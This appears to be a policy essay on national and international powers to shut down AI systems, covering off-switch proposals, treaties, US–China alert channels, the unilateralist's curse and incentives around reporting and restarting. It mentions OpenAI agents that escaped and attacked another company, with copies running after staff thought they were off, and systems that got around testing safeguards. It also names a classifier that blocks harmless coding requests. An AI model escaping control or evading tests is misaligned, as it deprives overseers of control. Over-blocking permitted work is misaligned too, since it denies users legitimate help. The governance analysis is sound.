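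The result for agents is even less certain, because Perez's definition includes self-driving cars and robots. Of the 30 agents with no technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents like OpenAI's. Neither explanation accounts for OpenAI's decision to let its test continue on June 27, since its staff had the authority and the means to stop the test.

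## Proposals for an international shutdown capacity

If the companies involved in the July attack had been based in different countries, no single government could have compelled them all to help end it. Two 2025 papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI together. So far, governments have agreed to much less, mainly to warn one another about serious incidents.

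### What an international off switch would consist of

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher mainly ask governments to build an "Off Switch" now and decide later whether to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They think a halt might have to last decades, because they expect AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn how to control it. They argue that people who reject this forecast should still want the switch, since the same measures would help keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

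The switch would have several levels, so governments could halt only some activities, or halt them for months rather than years. The first stage might be an emergency response to one dangerous system. A pause of months or years would follow, while governments prepared a longer moratorium.

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that a halt might require. They judge that 15 face no technological obstacle, 12 need significant work and 8 lack a working prototype. The table groups some of the measures by purpose.

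| What governments would have to do | Measures that need no new technology | Measures that need more work |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the chips are and what companies are building | Track chip shipments, require companies to report what their models can do | Build location checks into chips |
| Control the chips and the models | Restrict use at the data center, limit the release of open-weight models | Move AI chips into registered data centers, secure model weights against theft |
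| Verify that other countries comply | Inspect data centers, protect whistleblowers, spy | Inspect chip factories, place auditors inside AI companies |

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size. Each would declare its data centers, and the other would compare the declared chips with manufacturers' shipping records and send inspectors to count them. If something looked wrong, the inspectors could examine the machines' logs.

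The size limit is the weak point because better training methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, and unmonitored machines might eventually be enough. The list therefore also includes bans on some kinds of research, surveillance of researchers' computers, and tracking of where key researchers live and work. Barnett and colleagues concede that these measures would greatly expand governments' authority, but they argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require even more intrusive ones. This argument is persuasive only to people who already think a halt will probably be necessary.

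A simpler proposal is to stop making advanced AI chips. Only a few dozen factories produce them, and rival countries could check by satellite and from electricity use that those factories were idle, without inspecting any AI models. But existing chips would keep running, so this would slow future development without stopping a system that was already doing harm.

Barnett and Scher cite the treaty that bans biological weapons and the one that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. They admit that neither is a close match, because AI is likely to be extremely useful right up to the point where governments would have to stop it. The biological weapons treaty also failed to stop the Soviet Union, which joined it and then ran a large secret weapons program.

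### Emergencies, abuse and control by one country

If a rogue AI system had spread to only a few data centers, authorities could trace its network addresses and switch off the machines. Barnett and colleagues want cloud companies, online financial services and sites that offer freelance work to check that customers are real people, to make it harder for such a system to obtain money and computing power. If copies had reached personal computers around the world, finding them might be "effectively impossible". As last resorts, the researchers suggest studying shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics across a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyber weapons. The first two would also disable hospitals and water pumps, so a government would need to be very sure of the danger. Barnett and Scher do not say how many false alarms would be acceptable.

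They accept that someone could misuse the switch for authoritarian ends. To address this, they propose a treaty that binds every member equally and that members enforce together. One of their remaining research questions is how to stop hackers or an illegitimate government from taking control of the switch.

The proposals also leave open who would control the shutdown capacity, and mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each have a veto and could block any order against their own companies. A coalition without those two countries could cut off its own residents' access to AI systems and shut down data centers on its territory, but could not stop most leading developers.

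The United States could halt its own companies first, which would show that it took the danger seriously and give it time to negotiate. How much time would depend on how far ahead those companies were. A three-month lead would leave only three months to reach a deal with China and set up inspections, so Barnett and Scher think the two countries would probably have to stop at the same time in that case. They don't expect a purely American halt to last, because other countries would eventually catch up.

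The single-country scenario they fear most is a race in which the United States builds superintelligent AI first and uses its advantage to make everyone else stop. In their own judgment, this scenario carries a high risk of both war and permanent authoritarian rule. With an international switch, they judge the risk of war to be low and the risk of permanent authoritarian rule to be medium.

### Lighter arrangements and who has joined them

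In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed a joint statement on frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The leaders wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

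The Paris Call followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Companies as well as governments signed it. Developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The promise covers training and internal use, which the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's AI Act may not reach. But each company decides when to use its own controls, and the words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

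The commitment on warnings is weaker. The signatories recognize the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information quickly, but they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

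Governments have published different lists of who signed the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. New signatories could join after the meeting, which may explain the added countries, but not why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI and names nine companies instead of the Canadian list's ten. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by November 10, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

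Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He did not present an agreement to sign, and neither report mentions a power to shut systems down. Shared tests would still help with any later agreement, because governments can hardly agree to stop dangerous models if they measure danger differently.

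Agreed capability checkpoints would come closer to a halt. Employees in the AI industry proposed them in a July 2026 statement, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a September essay. A checkpoint generally pairs a measurable ability, such as a model copying itself to new machines without help, with a response fixed in advance, such as stopping development or tightening security. Checkpoints resemble a stock exchange's circuit breaker, except that a company could avoid triggering one by not testing for the ability, so they would need outside testers.

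The industry is divided on slowing down. According to McKee's *Who Can Say No?* (2026), leaders of the largest AI laboratories said in September that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, and that an agreement several executives signed with President Trump that month relies mainly on self-regulation.

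### Whether Washington and Beijing can warn each other

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies, but there is no public evidence that it works yet. Their officials discussed a notification system in September, despite deep mistrust and American accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Both governments did announce that they would create a "bilateral communication channel" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The channel is for "AI incidents" in the Chinese announcement and "SI incidents" in the American one, because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

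On November 10, Bessent confirmed the plan but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, just before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

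In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a secure line with China modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, according to Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Such a line would be useful only if both governments answered it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

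In 1971, Washington and Moscow also agreed on when to use their hotline. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war, and the country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI could require each government to report an escaped system and stop it under its own law. This would be far easier to accept than a shared off switch because neither country would have to give the other access to its machines.

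| Arrangement | Who has agreed to it | Who could stop an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| International off switch | No government | An authority that nobody has chosen yet |
| September statement | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Nobody new, because it only makes requests |
| Paris Call | Six or nine countries and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | Each company, for systems it controls |
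| Framework Guterres requested | No government yet | Undecided |
| US–China channel | The United States and China | Each government, under its own law |

### The nuclear precedent

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

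The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and exactly where. It must then share the information other countries need to protect people, such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather. Every member must have a contact point that is always available. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. The convention doesn't require anyone to shut down a reactor, and it sets no penalty for failing to report.

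The convention's record is mixed. Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, but within a week the head of the IAEA flew to Tokyo to ask for faster and fuller information. In the fall of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. France's radiation safety institute traced it to an area between the Volga River and the Ural Mountains, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country admitted responsibility. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so the country responsible could argue that it had no duty to report the release. A convention like this gives governments a procedure for reporting accidents but can't force them to use it.

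AI incidents would be harder to report and easier to hide than nuclear accidents. Other countries can measure radiation with their own instruments, whereas Hugging Face couldn't tell whose model had attacked it. A reactor's operators usually know quickly that something has gone wrong, but OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents had attacked another company. Such a delay would also hold up any warning from a government to other countries. The nuclear threshold would also trigger reporting too late for AI. When OpenAI's monitoring first flagged the agents, they had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Guterres's request for reports of near misses could cover an event like this.

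A warning about an AI incident could in one respect achieve more than a warning about radiation, because the country that receives it may be able to stop part of the incident. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped, rented machines in Chile and attacked a bank in Brazil. If the United States sent both governments the agents' account names and network addresses, Chile could have the machines disconnected and the bank could block the attackers. The same details might help criminals copy the attack, so governments would have to keep some of them confidential.

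### A joint capacity, national powers or neither

Supporters of a joint capacity can argue that when a country halts only its own companies, foreign rivals may overtake them, while an agreed halt would hold everyone back equally. A common rule could also bind powerful countries; in June, a single government cut off users everywhere. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI.

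An obvious objection is that the countries that matter most have not agreed to such limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would also have reason to cheat if it suspected the other of cheating. Supporters can answer that governments should therefore start counting chips now, because chips will become harder to track as they spread.

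Supporters of relying on national powers can point out that these powers already exist, work within hours and answer to national courts and voters. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling risks and found that almost all began with one party making one rule without waiting for the others. This is a good reason not to wait for a treaty before passing national laws, although such a sample may leave out rules that nobody else copied.

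National powers alone leave two problems. A government can't directly stop a system that another country's company runs abroad, and when it stops one at home, its allies may lose access too. The proposed limits on cutoffs among democracies address only the second problem. Shared warnings would help somewhat with the first if the other government was willing to act.

Opponents of both kinds of power argue that officials may use them to silence critics, as they have used internet shutdowns. An international switch would also give hackers one very valuable target, and a long halt would delay medicines and other benefits. In the incidents Perez studied, companies stopped slightly more AI systems than governments and courts did. On this view, governments should require good security and working shutdown controls but let companies decide when to shut a system down.

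The July attack is the best evidence against this, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents early and didn't. Someone outside the company needs the authority to act when its staff misjudge the danger. If legislators rejected every new proposal, the Commerce Department could still use export controls as it did in June, without the safeguards a new law could add.

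## How one country's shutdown decision affects the others

The table puts the five questions to all ten cases. "Undecided" marks a point that the supporters of a proposal have left open.

| Case | Who may order the stop | On what evidence | What it cuts, and for whom | Who reviews it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | An "unacceptable risk", with no published test | Two models, for everyone, though it named only foreigners | A lawsuit and a House hearing, both afterward | Talks with the company |
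| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Anything from one account to a whole system, worldwide | The Secretary, then an appeals court | No time limit or restart conditions |
| British data center clause (not adopted) | A senior minister | A compromise of a protected system that poses a catastrophic risk | An AI system or a whole building, including its foreign customers | Parliament, after a report within seven days | The operator reports and takes preventive measures |
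| EU, South Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese laws | Regulators, agency heads or the European Commission | A breach, a serious incident or imminent harm, depending on the law | Mostly a service or product in the home market | In the EU, the Court of Justice for Commission decisions | Usually a correction, with no full restart rules |
| Blocks on chatbots | Data protection or communications regulators | A breach of data or content law | One service, for the country's residents | Courts, for the Italian orders | Promises or listed conditions |
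| Sanctions | The government that lists the customer | The customer's ownership or conduct | One customer's services, in any country | The listing government's courts | Delisting or a license |
| Chip off switch (no prototype) | Whoever signs the licenses | Undecided | Everything on the chip, in any country | Undecided | A new license |
| Internet shutdowns | Governments, through the providers they license | Often no stated reason | A platform, a region or a country | Courts, usually after service returns | Officials decide |
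| OpenAI's escaped agents | OpenAI, without a government order | Alerts that its staff at first misjudged | Its own test and research model | Outside researchers, afterward | OpenAI decides |
| International off switch (proposal) | An authority that nobody has chosen | Undecided | Dangerous AI development and use worldwide | Undecided | Governments decide, perhaps after decades |

Many of these powers can cut off access for people in countries that had no part in the decision. Apart from the EU's procedure among its own members, none of the powers now in force gives another government a formal say.

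### Costs that fall abroad

A government can judge the danger of an AI system correctly and still make the wrong choice for the world. Suppose it learns that a system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that stopping the system would eliminate the danger. The stop would cost the country's own residents $0.1 billion in lost service and people abroad $0.4 billion. These figures and those in the next table are invented to illustrate the problem.

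| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm avoided at home | Cost at home | Expected harm avoided worldwide | Cost worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion at home, $10 billion abroad | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $2 billion at home, $38 billion abroad | $0.04 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |

When the harm is evenly shared, a government that counts only its own residents orders a shutdown, because it prevents 0.2 of harm to them and causes them a loss of only 0.1. The world as a whole is worse off, because the shutdown causes a total loss of 0.5 and prevents only 0.4 of harm. When most of the harm would fall abroad, the same government leaves the system running because this makes its residents 0.06 better off, although a shutdown would have left the world 0.3 better off.

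Better evidence might not settle the disagreement. If harm is shared evenly, a shutdown benefits the state that orders it, on balance, once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 percent, but it benefits the world as a whole only above 2.5 percent. If the harm falls mostly abroad, the threshold is 5 percent for the state and 1.25 percent for the world. Two governments could agree that the chance is 2 percent, yet one could want a shutdown and the other oppose it.

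A law could require officials to consider harm to other countries before they order a shutdown. Existing proposals seldom require anyone to consider the harm from a shutdown at all. According to Perez, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and he found only one other proposal that takes such harm into account. An official could also easily satisfy a duty to consider foreign hospitals by writing a paragraph about them and then doing what domestic voters wanted.

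Payments from other countries would give the ordering state a stronger reason to take them into account. In the example where most of the harm falls abroad, other countries could pay the state $0.2 billion to order the shutdown, and both sides would be better off. They could also pay a state to leave a useful system on. But if a government can earn money by not ordering a shutdown, it has a reason to threaten shutdowns it doesn't want.

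Countries that depend on foreign AI can reduce the damage from a shutdown without anyone's permission. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when AI fails, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water. If such backups halved the damage abroad in the example with evenly shared harm, the shutdown would do 0.3 in damage worldwide and prevent 0.4 in harm, making it worthwhile. Those institutions would pay for staff and equipment they seldom need, but this would cost much less than a national AI industry.

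### How many governments hold a switch

Suppose that any of ten states can stop a service worldwide, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake. The chance that all ten avoid a mistake in a given year is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of at least one mistaken stop.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". One of their examples is a group of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead. Even if all of them want what is best for the world, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, not the average one. If each party errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance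 that at least one of *N* parties acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For most AI services today, only the home state can cut off all users at once. Ten governments could each have that power if exported chips needed a license signed by all ten, since any one of them could refuse to sign.

The opposite problem arises when several states have to act together. If an agent has copies in five countries, and each country independently has a 90 percent chance of shutting down its copy, the chance that all five succeed is only about 59 percent (0.9<sup>5</sup>). To raise that to 90 percent, each country would have to be about 98 percent reliable. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, in which one party can block an action that the others support, and mention vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

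Both results assume that the states' decisions are independent, which is unlikely because governments read the same intelligence and follow their allies. If all ten states relied on the same reports and always erred together, the chance of a mistaken stop would be 5 percent a year instead of 40. Five host states that always acted or failed together would succeed 90 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence, demand a stronger case before acting alone, or vote. A simple voting rule would require more than one government to support a worldwide stop. The next table uses the same invented 5 percent error rate and adds an invented 20 percent chance that each state recognizes a real danger and acts on it.

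| States that must agree | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 40% | 89% |
| Two of ten | 9% | 62% |
| Three of ten | 1% | 32% |

Requiring a second government to approve a shutdown prevents most mistaken shutdowns but also lets many more real dangers continue. A reasonable compromise would let one government order a stop of a few days and require a second to extend it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse, in which one party's misjudgment is enough to trigger an action, is milder when someone can undo the action. They also warn that parties who disagree may waste effort undoing each other's decisions. Even a few days offline can be too long for a hospital without a backup.

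A vote among only the states that can shut down a system would exclude the market states, which may bear most of the harm from a shutdown. Bostrom and colleagues discuss giving everyone affected a vote and see moral reasons for it, but leave the matter open. If dozens of market states voted, an urgent shutdown would probably come too late.

The main objection Bostrom and colleagues consider is that lone dissenters have sometimes been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Similarly, a government that alone recognized a dangerous model might wait for others that never agreed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse does not automatically apply to every agent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that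 a sufficiently rational party can correct for it without talking to the others, by asking why nobody else wants to act.

Governments are poorly placed to correct themselves in this way, because they would have to know how many others had examined the same danger and decided against a stop. The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A government that gains from a stop while people abroad bear the harm has no error to correct, so sharing evidence would not change its mind.

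### Users who switch to other models

A shutdown achieves less when people can get the same abilities elsewhere. Some evidence from the June outage comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's data, Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of June 9 to 17.6 percent in the week of June 23, while the share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from zero to 6.7 percent.

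The post attributes Anthropic's loss mainly to GLM, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. GLM's maker released GLM-5.2, a strong and cheap open-weight model, during the outage, and many developers would have tried it anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1 percent before Fable 5 came out, so part of the fall was the end of a launch-week surge. GLM's starting share of zero is also doubtful, because the post's daily figures show an older GLM model with nearly 2 percent of the traffic in early June. OpenRouter's customers can also change models more easily than most businesses can. An analyst quoted in the post expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

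How long a shutdown can keep an ability out of circulation depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI used an index of overall capability, so the lag in hacking ability, the concern in June, may be different.

Such estimates also depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

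If these lags persist, stopping the leading model for three weeks could give defenders time to repair their software, but a year-long stop would mostly deprive lawful users of the model, since anyone could by then download a similar one. The protection ends sooner if a rival company already sells a comparable model. A stop can also increase the danger by sending people to models with weaker safeguards. CEPA makes this point about Chinese systems, many of which have fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and are beyond the reach of American export controls.

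Governments could reduce switching to other models by defining the dangerous ability and applying the same limit to every model that has it. Such a rule would take more services away from lawful users. It would also need the support of countries whose companies gain customers when a foreign competitor goes offline. If even one of them refused, users could switch to its models.

For open-weight models, the rule would have to apply to the sites where people download them. None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed is addressed to these sites. Taking down a newly released model would slow its spread, but would also remove a tool that defenders use, as Hugging Face did in July, and a backup for hospitals whose foreign supplier is cut off.

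### Opposite orders from two governments

A company that operates in several countries may receive conflicting orders. SAP would have faced such a conflict if the court in Delhi had ordered it to serve Nayara despite EU sanctions. The EU sometimes creates these conflicts deliberately. Since 1996 it has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, now mainly those on Cuba and Iran.

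Suppose an American company runs a medical assistant for German hospitals from a data center in Frankfurt. The US government orders the company to shut the system down everywhere, and the German government orders it to keep the system running for the hospitals. Regardless of which government is right about the danger, the company will probably obey the one that can punish it more. For most leading AI companies, that is the US government.

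Orders can also conflict over what the company must keep. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records. If those records contained Europeans' conversations, a data protection regulator might want them erased.

Governments could agree in advance on which order prevails, but each simple rule has a serious drawback:

- **The order to stop prevails.** This favors caution, but it gives every government with power over the company a switch, so mistaken stops become more common.
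- **The order to continue prevails.** Hospitals keep their service, but one government can shelter a dangerous system that all the others want stopped.
- **Each order applies only on the territory of the government that issued it.** Berlin decides for Frankfurt and Washington for Virginia. This is predictable, but the home state loses its ability to end a worldwide danger with a single order.

The territorial rule seems the best default for a system that only answers questions, because each country bears most of the consequences of its own choice. It would work badly for an agent attacking computers across borders, since a copy in one country could harm people in all the others. In that case, the order to stop should prevail for a few days while the governments confer. The territorial rule can work only if the Frankfurt data center has a copy of the weights and staff who may lawfully maintain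 it.

The conflict over records is easier to resolve. The company could seal them, let investigators see only what they need, and erase the personal data when the inquiry ends. People would have to wait longer for their data to be erased, and the sealed weights would be a target for thieves in the meantime.

### The effect on what companies report

A government needs information from companies to decide when to order a shutdown, but companies have a reason to withhold it if it could lead to a shutdown. For example, under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the Secretary could order a shutdown after determining that one had occurred. An honest report would therefore give the Secretary most of the legal grounds for shutting down the company's system.

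The risk of a shutdown can give a company a financial reason to hide an incident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a shutdown would cost the company $200 million, and reporting an incident would raise the chance of a shutdown from 1 percent to 10 percent. Reporting then has an expected cost of $18 million. If the company hides the incident for 30 days past the reporting deadline, the maximum fine, at $2 million a day, is $60 million. With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $12 million, so a company that cared only about money would hide the incident. It would report only if the chance of being caught exceeded 30 percent.

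Two provisions in the bill are meant to encourage openness. One exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws, and the other requires the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine. Neither reduces the chance of a shutdown, which is the greater harm in the example.

Evidence from June is mixed on whether the threat of a shutdown discourages companies from disclosing weaknesses. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every company's safeguards have some narrow weakness. Any reported weakness would then be dangerous to the model's developer. Yet after the order, Anthropic promised the government faster warnings about jailbreaks, and on June 30 it announced a program through which outside researchers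 could submit them. It made these commitments while negotiating the return of its models, so they provide little evidence of what a company would disclose when it wasn't under scrutiny.

Competitors may have the opposite incentive and report too much. CEPA points out that Amazon, whose findings led to the order, is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. A published severity scale for jailbreaks would make it harder to use a minor finding against a rival, but it would also show companies how to describe a serious problem so that it falls just below a threshold.

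Other sources of information would make hiding an incident riskier. California and Connecticut now forbid the largest AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, according to Perez. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's access and a right to publish, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. The arrangement is based on contracts, not law. Each additional person with such access could also leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model weights.

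A government could also promise to try milder measures before ordering a shutdown if a company reports a problem on time, unless lives are in immediate danger. Companies would then have less to fear from reporting honestly, but officials would sometimes have to leave a risky system running while they tested whether the milder measure worked.

Reporting deadlines differ between jurisdictions, which makes it harder for companies to decide what to report. From January 2027, New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days in most cases, and the EU's deadlines for high-risk systems range from 2 to 15 days. The first government to learn of a problem may order a shutdown before the others have received a report. Sharing reports automatically would close that gap, but each additional recipient with the power to order a shutdown would give the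 company another reason to disclose less.

### Who may switch a system back on

Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorize restarting a stopped AI system, or on what evidence. Of the ten cases, Italy's 2023 conditions for ChatGPT came closest to a complete set of restart rules. The British clause did not specify who would judge whether an operator had met its conditions, and neither the June order nor the AI Kill Switch Act contains any restart conditions.

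Perez proposes that every emergency order expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. The US Clean Air Act already contains a similar time limit. The regulator can issue an emergency order without first going to court when a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days.

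An expiry date on a shutdown order protects users from a government that forgets about the order or keeps it in force as leverage. But it could also let a dangerous system return because officials ran out of time to prove their case. Restart conditions written on the first day may also be wrong, because nobody may yet understand the fault. OpenAI was still finding running copies of models from the same family as its escaped model days after its staff had reported that they were all off. A workable order might expire after two weeks and require the government to publish restart conditions within the first few days.

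Restarting a service is harder if several governments have stopped it. If five governments must each approve its return and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five approve is only 59 percent, assuming they decide independently. Governments could agree to accept one another's test results, but companies would then take their models to the most lenient tester unless the governments first agreed on what the tests had to measure.

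Countries would have to decide who regains access to a system first after a shutdown. In June, organizations in the United States regained access to Mythos 5 before any allied government did. An international rule could put hospitals and cyber defenders first, wherever they are. Under that rule, the home state would give up some control over the trial of a repaired model, which it can supervise more easily among its own organizations.

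A shutdown in one country may also change the system that users elsewhere get back. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Programmers in other countries had to work with the changed system, although their governments took no part in the talks.
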